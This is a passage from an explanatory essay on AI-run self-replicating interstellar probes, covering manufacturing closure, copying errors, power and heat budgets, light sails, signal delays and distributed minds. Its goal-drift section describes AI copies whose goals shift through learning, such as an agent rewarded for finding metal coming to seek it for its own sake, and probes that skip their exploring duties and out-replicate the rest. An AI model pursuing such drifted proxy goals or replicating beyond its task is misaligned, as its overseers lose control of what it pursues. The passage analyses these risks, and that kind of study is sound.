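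His final objection to the manufacturing concerns closure. He argues that the last few per cent consist of the hardest things to make, and that a modern chip plant draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Shrinking it to fit inside a seed, he writes, "may be the entire problem". He mistakenly says that the NASA study assumed 90 to 96 per cent closure for its factory, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure.

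The argument about insulation is weaker than the one about chips. Several readers pointed out that some asteroids contain carbon compounds and water, which a factory could turn into methane and then plastics, so oil is a convenient source of carbon but not the only one. A chemical plant would add to the seed's mass and parts list, but industry already knows the chemistry. For chips, the best reply is Ellery's printed circuits, but Marinko's doubt is justified until somebody makes a useful computer that way from raw material.

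One reader proposed a compromise that needs no chip plant. A single factory ship would travel from star to star, using local metal to build probes that can't reproduce, until it ran out of "vitamins", the parts such as chips that it can't make and has to carry. This would suit an AI exploring a few dozen systems, if the factory survived the journeys.

### Do copying errors build up?

If the AI achieves full closure, every machine it uses will be built by machines that were themselves copies. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that small faults would accumulate in such a line until it died out.

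The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are themselves partly made of proteins, so a faulty ribosome may produce faulty ribosomes. In mathematical models of this process, the error rate settles at a stable level if ribosomes are accurate enough. If their accuracy falls below a certain threshold, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can't make proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above the threshold.

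Kowald uses a simple model to illustrate what would happen to probes below it. Each generation works only 95 per cent as well as its parent. The worse a probe works, the longer it takes to copy itself, and once its function drops to 10 per cent it can't do so at all:

replication time in years = 425 ÷ (function − 0.1)

| Generation | Function | Years to make the next copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
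| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 45 | Just under 10% | Never |

If each generation travels five light years to the next star, the line ends about 225 light years from home.

The model assumes that probes decline; it doesn't demonstrate it. Any constant loss, however small, eventually ends the line of probes. Kowald acknowledges this and accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe that avoids an error catastrophe, but he argues that they would have no reason to.

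A probe that makes its parts too carelessly never finishes a working copy, while one that makes them too carefully spends extra time on checks and throws away many usable parts. The fastest design lies in between, and Kowald expects it to fall below the threshold of accuracy that a line of probes needs to last forever. He thinks the builders will choose this design anyway, because he assumes they live for a few thousand years at most, so they want quick results from nearby stars and gain nothing from a line that never dies out.

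One kind of error, a corrupted description, is easy to prevent if a probe keeps several copies and compares them, as Freitas planned. His seed carries six memory stores, each holding about nine trillion bits. Three stay near the factory, and robots bury the other three on the far side of the moon. To read the description, the computer compares two stores chosen at random and, if they differ, uses a third to break the tie.

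This works as a majority vote among three copies. Let p be the chance that a particular bit is wrong in any one copy. The vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two of the three copies are wrong:

chance of a wrong result = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

When p is small, this is about 3p². If one bit in a million is wrong, a single copy of Freitas's description contains about nine million errors, and about 27 remain after the vote.

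This works only if the copies fail independently, which is a good reason to bury some of them far away. The computer also has to run the vote and write out clean copies before too many errors accumulate. If it does this ten times as often, p is a tenth as large each time and each vote leaves a hundredth as many errors. Over the same period, the total number of errors falls from about 27 to about 3. Engineers also use more efficient error-correcting codes, which store calculated check bits instead of whole extra copies.

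Voting can therefore keep the description, including the AI's program, almost unchanged for a very long time, although an AI might start pursuing a different goal even without a copying error. But voting does not correct the faults Kowald describes, which can build up "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. If a worn lathe cuts every shaft slightly too thin, comparing three shafts will not reveal the error, because all three are too thin by the same amount.

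Manufactured parts need inspection. Freitas's design included robots called Verifiers, which would test samples of ore, chemicals and finished parts. Suppose a machine has 1,000 essential parts and each has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. Without inspection, the chance that all 1,000 are good is about 1 in 23,000. If an inspector catches 95 per cent of the faulty parts and the factory replaces them with others that pass, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. A second, independent inspector that is equally good raises it to about 97.5 per cent.

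Independence is harder to achieve here than with memory stores, because the factory also makes the inspectors. A gauge with the same fault as the lathe will approve every bad shaft. Whether faults build up depends on how much of a parent's inaccuracy passes to its offspring, and a simple formula shows both of the outcomes that biologists found:

next generation's error = new error + b × present error

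If each generation adds 1 per cent of new error and inherits half of its parent's error, so that b is 0.5, the total error levels off at 2 per cent. If b is 1.2, because inaccurate machines make even less accurate ones, the error passes 25 per cent in ten generations and keeps growing.

A factory can keep b low by checking its machines against something that isn't a copy. Each generation can measure its tools against the wavelength of light from a given kind of atom, which is the same everywhere, instead of against its parent's ruler. Machines can also produce parts more accurate than themselves. Since the nineteenth century, engineers have made very flat plates by working three rough ones against each other in pairs, without needing a flat plate to start with.

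A final safeguard is to repeat the Fertility Test in every generation and launch only probes of a design that has just produced a working copy. This would catch faults that no single inspection reveals, but it would roughly double the time each generation takes. Natural selection would also give some protection. Freitas expects probes that copy themselves more accurately to leave more working descendants, so the less accurate lines would tend to die out first. Kowald's model leaves out this effect by giving every probe the same 5 per cent loss.

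All of this takes time, so Kowald's claim about motives still matters. It is most convincing for builders who want results within their own lifetimes. An AI with an open-ended exploratory goal may have no such deadline, because it can value a discovery made by the hundredth generation as highly as one made by the first. It would have good reason to accept slower copying in exchange for a lineage that lasts. An AI sent to answer three questions about one planet would have less reason to do so, because a design that fails after 45 generations would be more than good enough for that mission.

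## Energy, heat and travel between stars

A self-copying factory is no use to an AI unless it reaches another star in working order. Once there, the AI also needs power to think and a way to get rid of the heat this produces. Every kilogram of equipment for power and cooling makes the journey harder.

### How much an AI weighs

*Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) estimates the mass of a probe whose main cargo is a computer as powerful as a human brain. Hein assumes that such a computer performs 10²⁰ operations a second, extrapolates hardware trends to 2050, and budgets about 100 megawatts of power.

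| Part of the probe | Mass | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 40 tonnes | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilogram |
| Solar cells | 100 tonnes | 1 kilowatt of power per kilogram |
| Radiators | 100 tonnes | 1 kilowatt of heat per kilogram |
| Other systems | 20 tonnes | Half the mass of the computers |
| Total | 260 tonnes | |

His table lists the total as 260,000 tonnes, but the unit should be kilograms. The estimate covers only what arrives at the star, so it leaves out the launch engines and their fuel.

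Solar cells and radiators make up 200 of the 260 tonnes, so the total depends heavily on how many operations the AI needs and how much power each one takes. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred-thousandth of Hein's figure, are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 per cent.

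Chips have also improved faster than Hein expected. His figures imply 10¹² operations a second per watt in 2050. Nvidia's H100 chip already reaches 1.4 × 10¹² in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, and Meta's MTIA reaches up to 2.1 × 10¹², according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Efficiency has kept rising by roughly 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so 2 × 10¹² is a cautious estimate for 2026.

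A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, or 16 kilograms for every 10¹⁵ operations a second. With Hein's other assumptions unchanged, the budget becomes:

| Operations a second | Power for the chips | Solar cells and radiators | Computers and other systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.5 kilowatts | 1 kilogram | 24 kilograms | 25 kilograms |
| 10¹⁷ | 50 kilowatts | 100 kilograms | 2.4 tonnes | 2.5 tonnes |
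| 10²⁰ | 50 megawatts | 100 tonnes | 2,400 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes |

The bottom row uses Hein's figure for the brain and gives a probe almost ten times heavier than his. Chips are already as efficient as he hoped for 2050, but servers are still about 40 times too heavy. Much of a server's mass is casing, fans and power supplies, which a spacecraft designer could cut but would have to partly replace with shielding.

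The top row is probably too low for a useful AI. Carlsmith warns that a computer also needs enough memory and fast data transfer, and large language models need several chips just to hold their parameters. But even ten times as much hardware would weigh a quarter of a tonne, about a thousandth as much as Hein's probe. That is still far less than the mining and manufacturing equipment, which weighed hundreds of tonnes in Freitas's design.

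Hein also describes a "waiting paradox", in which mission planners keep postponing the launch because next year's computer will be lighter. This reason to wait mostly disappears if the computer is already a small part of the load.

### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away, but in space there is nothing around the craft to do so. A spacecraft could boil a liquid and vent the steam, but it would eventually run out of liquid. Over a long mission it can only radiate heat as infrared light. For an ideal surface at temperature T, in kelvins, the formula is:

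watts per square metre = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

At 300 K, or 27 °C, an ideal radiator emits about 460 watts per square metre of surface. A computer that uses one megawatt therefore needs about 2,200 square metres of radiating surface, or a panel of half that area if both sides face empty space. Doubling the temperature to 600 K multiplies the output by 16, so about 136 square metres of surface are enough.

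Hein's 100 tonnes of radiators would have to run hot to shed 100 megawatts. At 300 K, they would need about 109,000 square metres of two-sided panel, so each square metre, including its pipes and coolant, could weigh no more than 0.9 kilograms. At 600 K, each square metre could weigh nearly 15 kilograms.

Ordinary chips stop working well below 600 K, so a craft with hot radiators needs a heat pump. To move heat from chips at 350 K to a radiator at 600 K, even a perfect pump uses 0.71 watts for each watt it moves, and the radiator has to shed that energy too. The radiator would be about a fifth of the size needed at 350 K, but the power supply would have to produce at least 71 per cent more power.

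Starlight makes cooling harder. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a surface facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, three times what it could radiate at 300 K. Radiators therefore have to stay edge-on to the star or in the shade. Hein's design includes one shield against starlight and another between the hot computer and its radiators.

Better chips would reduce the heat, but only down to a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

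minimum heat = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Hein's paper prints a value a hundred times smaller, which would be right at 3 K.)

A chip that performs 2 × 10¹² operations per joule uses about 170 million times as much energy for each operation as the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. But one operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 170,000 times the minimum. If efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, chips would reach that limit in about 36 years, though chipmakers may well meet other obstacles first.

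Computing at a lower temperature reduces Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but makes heat harder to shed. At 150 K the limit is half what it is at 300 K, but each square metre of radiator sheds only a sixteenth as much heat. A computer working at the limit would therefore need eight times the radiator area to compute at the same speed. An AI with plenty of power but little metal for radiators might prefer to run at a higher temperature.

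### The cost of carrying fuel

Any object moving at a tenth of the speed of light has an enormous amount of energy:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

For Hein's 260 tonnes, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly a fifth of the energy the world uses in a year. A 25-kilogram probe would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in a little over four months. Both figures assume that all the energy goes into moving the probe, and no engine comes close to that efficiency.

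A rocket wastes much of its energy because it has to accelerate the fuel that it will burn later. How much fuel it needs depends on how fast its exhaust leaves the engine:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Chemical rockets cannot reach a tenth of light speed, about 30,000 kilometres a second. The best have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, so the ratio of the rocket's fuelled mass to its empty mass would have to be a number with nearly 2,900 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

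If a fusion engine instead had an exhaust speed of 10,000 kilometres a second, about what the Daedalus designers hoped for, the ratio would be e³, or about 20, and Hein's probe would weigh 5,200 tonnes at launch. But it would have no fuel left to brake and would fly past its destination. To stop, it would have to start braking with 20 times its final mass, and the engine would first have to bring all of that braking fuel up to speed. The ratio would then be 20 × 20, or about 400, and the launch mass would rise to about 105,000 tonnes.

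Halving the cruising speed brings the ratio back down to 20, braking included. A journey of ten light years would then take 200 years instead of 100. An AI with no deadline might consider the lower ratio worth the extra century, provided the spacecraft lasts.

Antimatter would release much more energy per kilogram than fusion, but an antimatter rocket would still need a lot of fuel to reach another star. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* mentions a two-stage design that the NASA scientist Robert Frisbee described in 2003. The rocket could reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, in about 40 years, but would need more than 815,000 tonnes of fuel.

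### Getting a push from outside

A spacecraft can avoid carrying fuel if something else accelerates it. In a gravity assist, it swings past a moving planet and takes a tiny part of the planet's orbital energy. This uses no fuel, but planets move too slowly to bring the craft near the speed needed for interstellar travel. The craft gains more if it also fires an engine at its closest approach, because the same burn adds more energy when the craft is moving faster.

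The physicist Gregory Matloff has compared ways to reach Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light years away. The speeds for nuclear engines and the travel time for the aluminium sail below follow from figures in Universe Today. Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to use lasers to send tiny craft past the star, is included for comparison.

| Method | Speed in kilometres a second | Years to Alpha Centauri |
|---|---|---|
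| Gravity assists alone, like Voyager 1 | 17 | About 70,000 |
| Gravity assist with an engine burn | 41 | About 31,000 |
| Fusion engine | 100 | 13,100 |
| Nuclear reactor with electric engines | 200 | 6,550 |
| Solar sail made of aluminium | 300 | About 4,400 |
| Solar sail made of graphene | Over 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Starshot's laser sail | 60,000 | About 20 |

Matloff's fusion engine is far less ambitious than Daedalus, so his figure doesn't show the most that fusion could do.

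Sails work because light pushes on whatever it hits. Williams (2026), in *Interstellar Travel IV*, considers solar, magnetic and laser sails the most plausible ways at present to reach another star within a human lifetime. Sunlight weakens quickly with distance, but a laser can keep a sail under intense light for longer. The laser and its power supply stay at home, where mass doesn't matter. For a perfect mirror at low speed, the push is:

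force = 2 × laser power ÷ speed of light

Starshot's planned 100-gigawatt beam would push a sail with a force of only about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of a 68-kilogram person. That could accelerate a craft of a few grams to a fifth of light speed in minutes. Hein's 260-tonne probe would need about 370 years of the same beam to reach a tenth of light speed, even if its sail weighed nothing and the beam never spread out.

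The push also weakens as the sail speeds up, because the Doppler effect lengthens the wavelength of the light reaching the sail and reduces the light's momentum. Li (2026), in *Relativistic Lightsail Propulsion Dynamics*, finds that a sail therefore gains most of its speed early. At a fifth of light speed, the push on a perfect mirror has fallen by a third.

### Laser sails in 2026

No laser has driven a spacecraft to another planet, let alone a star. Starshot would use about 100 million small lasers, locked together to act as one, to push sails about five metres wide and less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. According to Benford's *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), the array's size and power are about 100,000 times beyond what engineers can build now. The array would also have to correct for air turbulence millions of times a second.

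Starshot's sponsor, Breakthrough Initiatives, paused the project in 2024, and people involved disagree about how well it went. James Benford, who led the sail team for several years, argues in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* that it met its aim of finding credible solutions to the main problems, though he acknowledges that these are only concepts and need experiments. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that most of the promised $100 million never arrived. Philip Lubin, whose ideas helped start the project, said his group got less than $200,000 over eight years. Benford puts total spending at about $25 million.

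According to both accounts, researchers found no basic flaw in the plan, but lasers cost far too much. One former participant told Scientific American that the price has to fall from $100 a watt to between one and five cents a watt. Lasers totaling 100 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion at the current price and $1 billion to $5 billion at the lower one.

Students at Cornell University have deployed free-flying light sails in orbit (Williams, 2026, *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*). At Delft University of Technology, Norder, Keşkekler and Norte tested a mirror two millimetres wide and 200 nanometres thick, held at the corners by thin tethers (2026, *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails*). The mirror was made of silicon nitride, the leading material for Starshot's sail, and had a pattern of tiny holes that made it highly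 reflective. A 210-watt laser pushed it 1.75 thousandths of a millimetre in about 50 millionths of a second.

Within a few thousandths of a second, the mirror was moving more because heat bent it than because light pushed it. The beam warmed the centre more than the edges, and simulations suggest that a difference of only 8 °C is enough to make such a thin sheet buckle. The light was about 3 per cent as intense as Starshot's beam. Norder and colleagues expect worse buckling in space, because air helped cool the mirror in the laboratory. They think designers could vary the pattern of holes to control how a sail bends, but nobody has yet shown that this works at full power.

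They also calculate that a 48-megawatt beam could accelerate a similar sail, 45 centimetres wide and carrying one gram, to about 90 kilometres a second in five minutes. The sail could reach Mars in 29 days, but would take about 14,500 years to reach Alpha Centauri.

### Stopping at the other end

Starshot's craft would fly past their target without stopping. At a fifth of light speed, one would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 42 minutes. To drill through ice or build a factory, an AI would have to brake, and there would be no laser at its destination to slow it down.

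A magnetic sail could do much of the braking without fuel. The craft unrolls a large loop of superconducting wire and runs a current through it. The loop's magnetic field pushes against charged particles in the thin gas between the stars, which slows the craft. This works best at high speed, so an electric sail, made of long charged wires, takes over when the craft is slower. Hein suggests using both after a launch by laser.

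A laser could also help stop a probe if a mirror ahead of it reflected the beam back. Benford mentions this method for arrivals at Mars, along with a second laser array built there. The first probe to reach another star has to stop by itself, but if it then builds a laser array there, later probes can travel without most of their braking equipment.

### Pulsars as launchers

In *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (October 2026), the astrophysicist Zaza Osmanov proposes using pulsars to launch probes, so that nobody would have to build a launcher. A pulsar is a collapsed star that spins rapidly and has an extremely strong magnetic field. Osmanov calculates how a tiny, electrically charged probe would move in that field. It would slide outwards along a magnetic field line, like a bead on a spinning wire, speeding up as it went, until the field was too weak to hold it and it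 flew off.

The fastest pulsars could accelerate such a probe to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light. Ordinary pulsars, which spin more slowly, could accelerate one to at least 4 per cent. The calculation assumes straight field lines and a shell with the strength of graphene, loaded to a tenth of its limit.

The probes would have a radius of only 10 to 1,000 nanometres, and Osmanov accepts that the smallest could probably do only simple tasks. If a tenth of each probe's volume were solid carbon, the smallest would contain about 46,000 atoms and the largest about 46 billion, fewer than the number of parameters in many large language models. The probes would also have to survive accelerations billions of times the Earth's gravity, and they would have no way to slow down. Pulsars might therefore scatter very small sensors, but they are a poor way to send an AI, which would first have to travel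 to a pulsar.

### Damage on the way

At a tenth of the speed of light, a dust grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits a spacecraft with the energy of about 100 grams of TNT. Most interstellar grains are far smaller and would only wear the surface away, but a longer journey gives a craft more chances to hit a large one. Interstellar gas is also harmful, because at that speed its hydrogen nuclei act as radiation. A thin metal plate at the front can stop those nuclei, but cosmic rays come from all sides and some pass through thick shielding.

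Starshot's flat craft could turn edge-on to its direction of travel, which would reduce the area exposed to dust by a factor of about four million. Benford adds that, according to some studies, dust would pass through such a thin sail and do almost no damage, so only the payload would need protection. Hein's probe is harder to protect because of its huge panels. But it doesn't need solar cells or radiators between stars, so it could fold them behind a shield.

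Another answer is to send many probes and accept losses. Explaining Science's *Breakthrough Starshot* (2026) describes a plan to launch thousands, because dust, equipment failures and bad aim would stop most of them. If each probe had a 1 per cent chance of arriving, independently of the others, sending 300 would give a 95 per cent chance that at least one arrived. That calculation would not hold if all 300 shared a design fault.

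Ageing is a shared fault of this kind, because every probe of one design contains the same materials. Marinko notes that engineers have only about 50 years of data on how well machines last in space, from the two Voyager craft. The Voyagers still work partly because they carry spare systems and engineers have switched off instruments. Over longer periods, radiation makes materials brittle, metals slowly stretch under load, and atoms drift across solder joints. Tin grows fine whiskers that can cause short circuits, and clean metal parts can weld themselves together in a vacuum. The same processes would damage repair robots.

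How serious this objection is depends on speed. Marinko considers voyages of tens of thousands of years, for which there is almost no relevant evidence. At a tenth of light speed, the AI's ten-light-year journey takes a century, only twice as long as the Voyager probes have lasted. A faster craft ages less on the way, but each dust grain does more damage and the launch takes more energy.

### Travelling light and thinking on arrival

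These limits favour a small probe, at least for the first visit. McInnes (2026), in *Interstellar Travel May Soon Be Within Reach*, also expects the first scouts to be compact probes with sails. But a heavier craft can carry a better transmitter, so the smallest probe isn't always the best. Benford reports that in designs that minimise cost, the best speed falls only with the fourth root of the mass, so a probe that travels half as fast can be 16 times heavier. Starshot aims to return only 100 kilobytes of data, so an AI that could analyse its findings on the spot would make much better use of the link.

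An AI also has good reason to shut down between the stars, as Hein proposes, because solar cells are useless there. Running even a 500-watt computer continuously would take about 100 kilograms of the plutonium generators used on past spacecraft, several times the computer's mass. A one-kilogram generator with a small battery could run it for about 14 minutes a day, long enough to check for faults and start repairs. The plutonium loses half its heat every 88 years, so a journey of a thousand years would need another source.

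The AI would have to do most of its thinking after it reached a star. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, supplying Hein's 100 megawatts would take about a quarter of a square kilometre of solar cells that turn 30 per cent of sunlight into electricity. Ten times farther out, it would take a hundred times the area. Hein would put the probe as close to the star as its heat shield allows. He suggests that more advanced builders might keep only the solar collectors there and beam the power to computers farther out, where radiators work better.

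The AI could arrive with a small computer and expand it. Mirrors and radiator panels are mostly thin metal, which a factory can make long before it can make chips, so the probe could save its cargo space for processors. But computers near the star might be far from the places the AI explores. A robot on an icy planet five times as far from its star as Earth is from the Sun would wait about 80 minutes for a reply from those computers.

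## One mind or many: distance, coordination and drifting goals

If the ice cracks under that robot, advice that takes 80 minutes to arrive will come too late. The robot needs enough intelligence to escape on its own, and an AI that equips all its robots this way may end up as many minds instead of one. A distributed AI counts here as a single agent if its parts follow one plan based on what all of them have learned. Whether they can do that depends on how long they can wait to hear from one another.

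### How far apart the parts can be

A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. Mars is between 0.37 and 2.67 AU from Earth (Hippke, 2019, *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*), so a signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to get there. Since 18 November 2026, a signal has taken a full day to reach Voyager 1 (Greenwood, 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*). No technology can shorten these delays, because signals can't travel faster than light.

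A computer can go through far more processing steps than a brain during the same wait. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's comparison of a neuron, which fires at most about 200 times a second, with a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second.

| From Earth to | One-way delay | Processor cycles before a reply |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 5 billion |
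| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 0.7 to 5 trillion |
| Voyager 1 | 1 day | 350 trillion |
| The nearest star | Over 4 years | Over 500 quadrillion |

A neuron would need about 300 days to fire five billion times. This exaggerates the difference in thinking speed, because billions of neurons work at once and a language model needs a great many cycles to produce one word. But even an AI that thought no faster than a person could think a lot in the 44 minutes a reply from Mars can take.

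Brains have the same problem on a small scale. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) attributes the human response time of about a tenth of a second to the size of the brain and the speed of nerve signals. The larger an agent is, the longer it takes to make a decision that draws on all its parts.

Suppose a robot reports a problem to a distant mind and waits for orders. The report has to travel there, the mind has to think, and the orders have to travel back:

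shortest response time = 2 × distance ÷ speed of light + thinking time

If the robot needs an answer sooner than that, something nearby has to decide. The same formula gives the greatest distance from which a central mind can control the robot. If a drill has to stop within one second of hitting rock, and the mind needs 0.2 seconds to think, the mind can be at most 120,000 kilometres away, less than a third of the distance to the Moon.

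Real links are worse than the formula suggests. McBrayer, Chai and Judd found in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* that contact with a crew could fail for several days. Voyager's engineers generally wait to learn whether one command has worked before sending the next, which slows repairs. Gohd (2026) reports in *Voyager 1 team, unbowed by communications glitch, celebrates epic 1-light-day distance milestone* that they were dealing with a communication fault when the craft passed one light-day from Earth.

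A central mind can still make some urgent decisions in advance. It might program the drill to stop whenever the load on its motor doubles, so the drill needs only a simple controller. The robot needs its own intelligence for emergencies the central mind didn't foresee, and there will probably be many of these on an unexplored planet.

In *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to imaginary computers large enough to surround a star or a black hole. They suggest that whether such a system is one intelligence or a loose federation may depend more on delay than on power. Around a star like the Sun, messages would take about ten minutes. They propose layers that run at different speeds, with fast local controllers, regional coordinators, and a slow global layer that sets the goals of the faster ones.

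An AI distributed across many copies could act as a single agent on decisions that can wait a year, and as many separate agents on decisions needed within a minute. When the copies are at different stars, nearly all decisions about drilling, repairs and landing are that urgent.

### Central minds, equal minds and separate copies

The AI could steer simple sub-probes from one powerful computer on a main probe. Hein and Baxter consider this efficient but risky, because the whole mission depends on the main probe. They also describe a system in which every probe has similar computing power. It would be more reliable, but the AI might have to make the extra computers, including their chips, on site. The AI could decentralize further by making independent copies of itself that work without regular contact.

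| | One central mind | Equal minds that share data | Independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent decisions | Slow, unless planned in advance | Fast | Fast |
| Joint decisions | Fast once the reports arrive | Slow, because the minds must consult | None |
| If one powerful computer fails | The mission ends | The others continue with the data it shared | The others continue without its data |
| Hardware | One powerful computer and simple robots | A powerful computer and a good radio at every site | A powerful computer at every site |

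Signal delay matters little within a few thousand kilometres, so an AI orbiting the icy planet could well steer its robots itself and keep a spare computer on the ground. To operate at another star, it would need a complete mind there, because signals would take years to arrive.

Having several minds protects the mission against accidents. If there are four copies of the AI, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or 0.81 per cent.

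A shared design flaw undoes most of this. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the design has a flaw that destroys every copy. If it doesn't, each copy has a 22.2 per cent chance of failing for some reason of its own. The total risk to any one copy is still 30 per cent, but for n copies:

chance that all fail = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222ⁿ

| Copies | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, with the shared flaw |
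|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

Extra copies can never bring the risk below 10 per cent. Copies of an AI are especially likely to share flaws because they start with the same program. If that program overestimates how much weight a certain kind of ice can bear, all four copies will drive onto that ice. Using several different designs would help, but it would also make it harder to confirm that they all have the same goal.

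### An AI that travels as a signal

An AI can avoid some of the problems of distance by moving to where decisions have to be made. Hein and Baxter describe an AI that explores a star system and then transmits itself, with what it has learned, to a probe at another star. It could return home in the same way, or people could transmit a better AI to replace an old one. Hippke points out that the journey would take no time for the AI, since it isn't running on the way.

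But the method speeds up only later visits, because the first probe has to bring or build the receiver and the computer.

The link also has to be fast enough. In *A Starshot Communication Downlink*, Parkin (2020) calculated that a Starshot craft with a 100-watt laser could send 260 to 1,500 bits a second from Alpha Centauri to a 30-metre telescope on Earth, or roughly one to six gigabytes a year. That is ample for the 100 kilobytes that Starshot aims to return, but too slow for sending an AI. A model with 500 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up a terabyte, and Hippke allows a thousand times as much for a human brain.

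| Data rate | To send 1 terabyte | To send 1,000 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 260 bits a second | 975 years | 975,000 years |
| 1 million bits a second | 93 days | 250 years |
| 1 billion bits a second | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

Lubin, Messerschmitt and Morrison (2018), in *Challenges in Scientific Data Communication from Low-Mass Interstellar Probes*, expect small craft to spend years or even decades sending their findings home. An AI with a factory could do much better. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) gives the approximate relation:

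data rate ∝ (transmitter width)² × (receiver width)² × power ÷ (distance)²

If the AI built a transmitter ten times as wide as Starshot's and gave it a hundred times the power, the data rate would rise 10,000-fold. It could then send a terabyte in about five weeks. A relay station halfway would quadruple that rate, because each signal would travel half as far.

Sending an AI out to a probe is easier because the transmitter at home can be enormous. But the probe has to be listening when the signal arrives, so *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes* (2017) suggests setting the times in advance.

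A spacecraft carrying stored data can deliver very large amounts sooner than a signal can, and Curtis and colleagues also suggest this method for their giant minds. Over ten light years, a courier at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years. A signal takes ten years plus transmission time, so at a million bits a second the courier is faster for more than about 350 terabytes.

If the AI deletes the original as soon as it has sent the copy, a failed transmission leaves neither. If it waits for confirmation from ten light years away, both will exist for at least ten years and will learn different things in that time.

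### How goals could drift

An AI that wants to learn about planets has a reason to make sure its copies want the same thing. A copy that came to care only about making more copies would use metal that could have gone into telescopes, a loss by the standard of the AI's current goal. The Gödel machine in Hein and Baxter's paper likewise judges any change to itself, even a change to its goal, by its current goal. But this protects only against changes the AI makes deliberately.

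Learning could change a goal by accident. Suppose a copy gets a reward for finding metal because metal is useful for telescopes. It might come to seek metal for its own sake, like the agent that learned to collect keys. Comparing stored copies of the program would reveal a corrupted file, but not whether a learned change was good. In present-day language models, goals and knowledge of the world are mixed together in the same parameters.

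Copies can also develop different goals if they encounter different evidence. If their goal is to find life, one copy might find a chemical system that grows but doesn't reproduce and decide that it counts as life, while another might never have to decide. The two would then be looking for slightly different things, even though their goals were still worded the same way.

Once probes copy themselves, selection can turn a rare change into a common one, even if no probe wants to take over. Suppose 1,000 probes each make one copy every 1,000 years and spend half that time exploring. One faulty probe skips the exploring and makes a copy every 500 years. Ignoring travel, each kind would number about a million after 10,000 years. After another 5,000 years, the non-explorers would outnumber the explorers by 33 to one.

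### Probes that eat probes

A probe might find it easier to take another probe apart for materials than to mine an asteroid. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled what would happen if some probes mutated into predators of this kind. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists apply to animals such as foxes and rabbits, and ran them at each of 500 stars:

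change in ordinary probes = new copies − probes eaten − departures + arrivals

change in predators = new copies made from eaten probes − breakdowns − departures + arrivals

Ordinary probes copy themselves more slowly as their number approaches the maximum that a star's resources can support, which Forgan set at 20,000 in his main run. Predators can reproduce only by eating ordinary probes. The stars don't move, and their raw material never runs out.

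In the main run, both populations rose and fell over about nine million years, and the swings shrank until the numbers settled. With Forgan's figures and no travel between stars, the equations settle at 1,000 ordinary probes and about 430 predators per star. Predators therefore reduce the ordinary probes to 5 per cent of the number a star could support. When Forgan let conditions vary from star to star, the populations kept fluctuating, but many ordinary probes still survived.

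The result depends heavily on what predators can eat. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, argue that a probe that mutates into a predator could probably still use rock and metal. It would therefore keep multiplying when prey became scarce, unlike foxes that run out of rabbits. In this version of the model, predators completely replace the original probes, even if the mutation happens only once.

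Forgan and Chen and colleagues both asked how many probes there would be, and both found that predators would leave plenty. For an AI that wants the probes to explore, the difference between the two models is crucial, because in Chen and colleagues' model no original explorers remain. Neither model is a forecast, because the rates are illustrative and the probes can't defend themselves, cooperate or notice what is happening, as intelligent probes might.

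### Keeping copies under control

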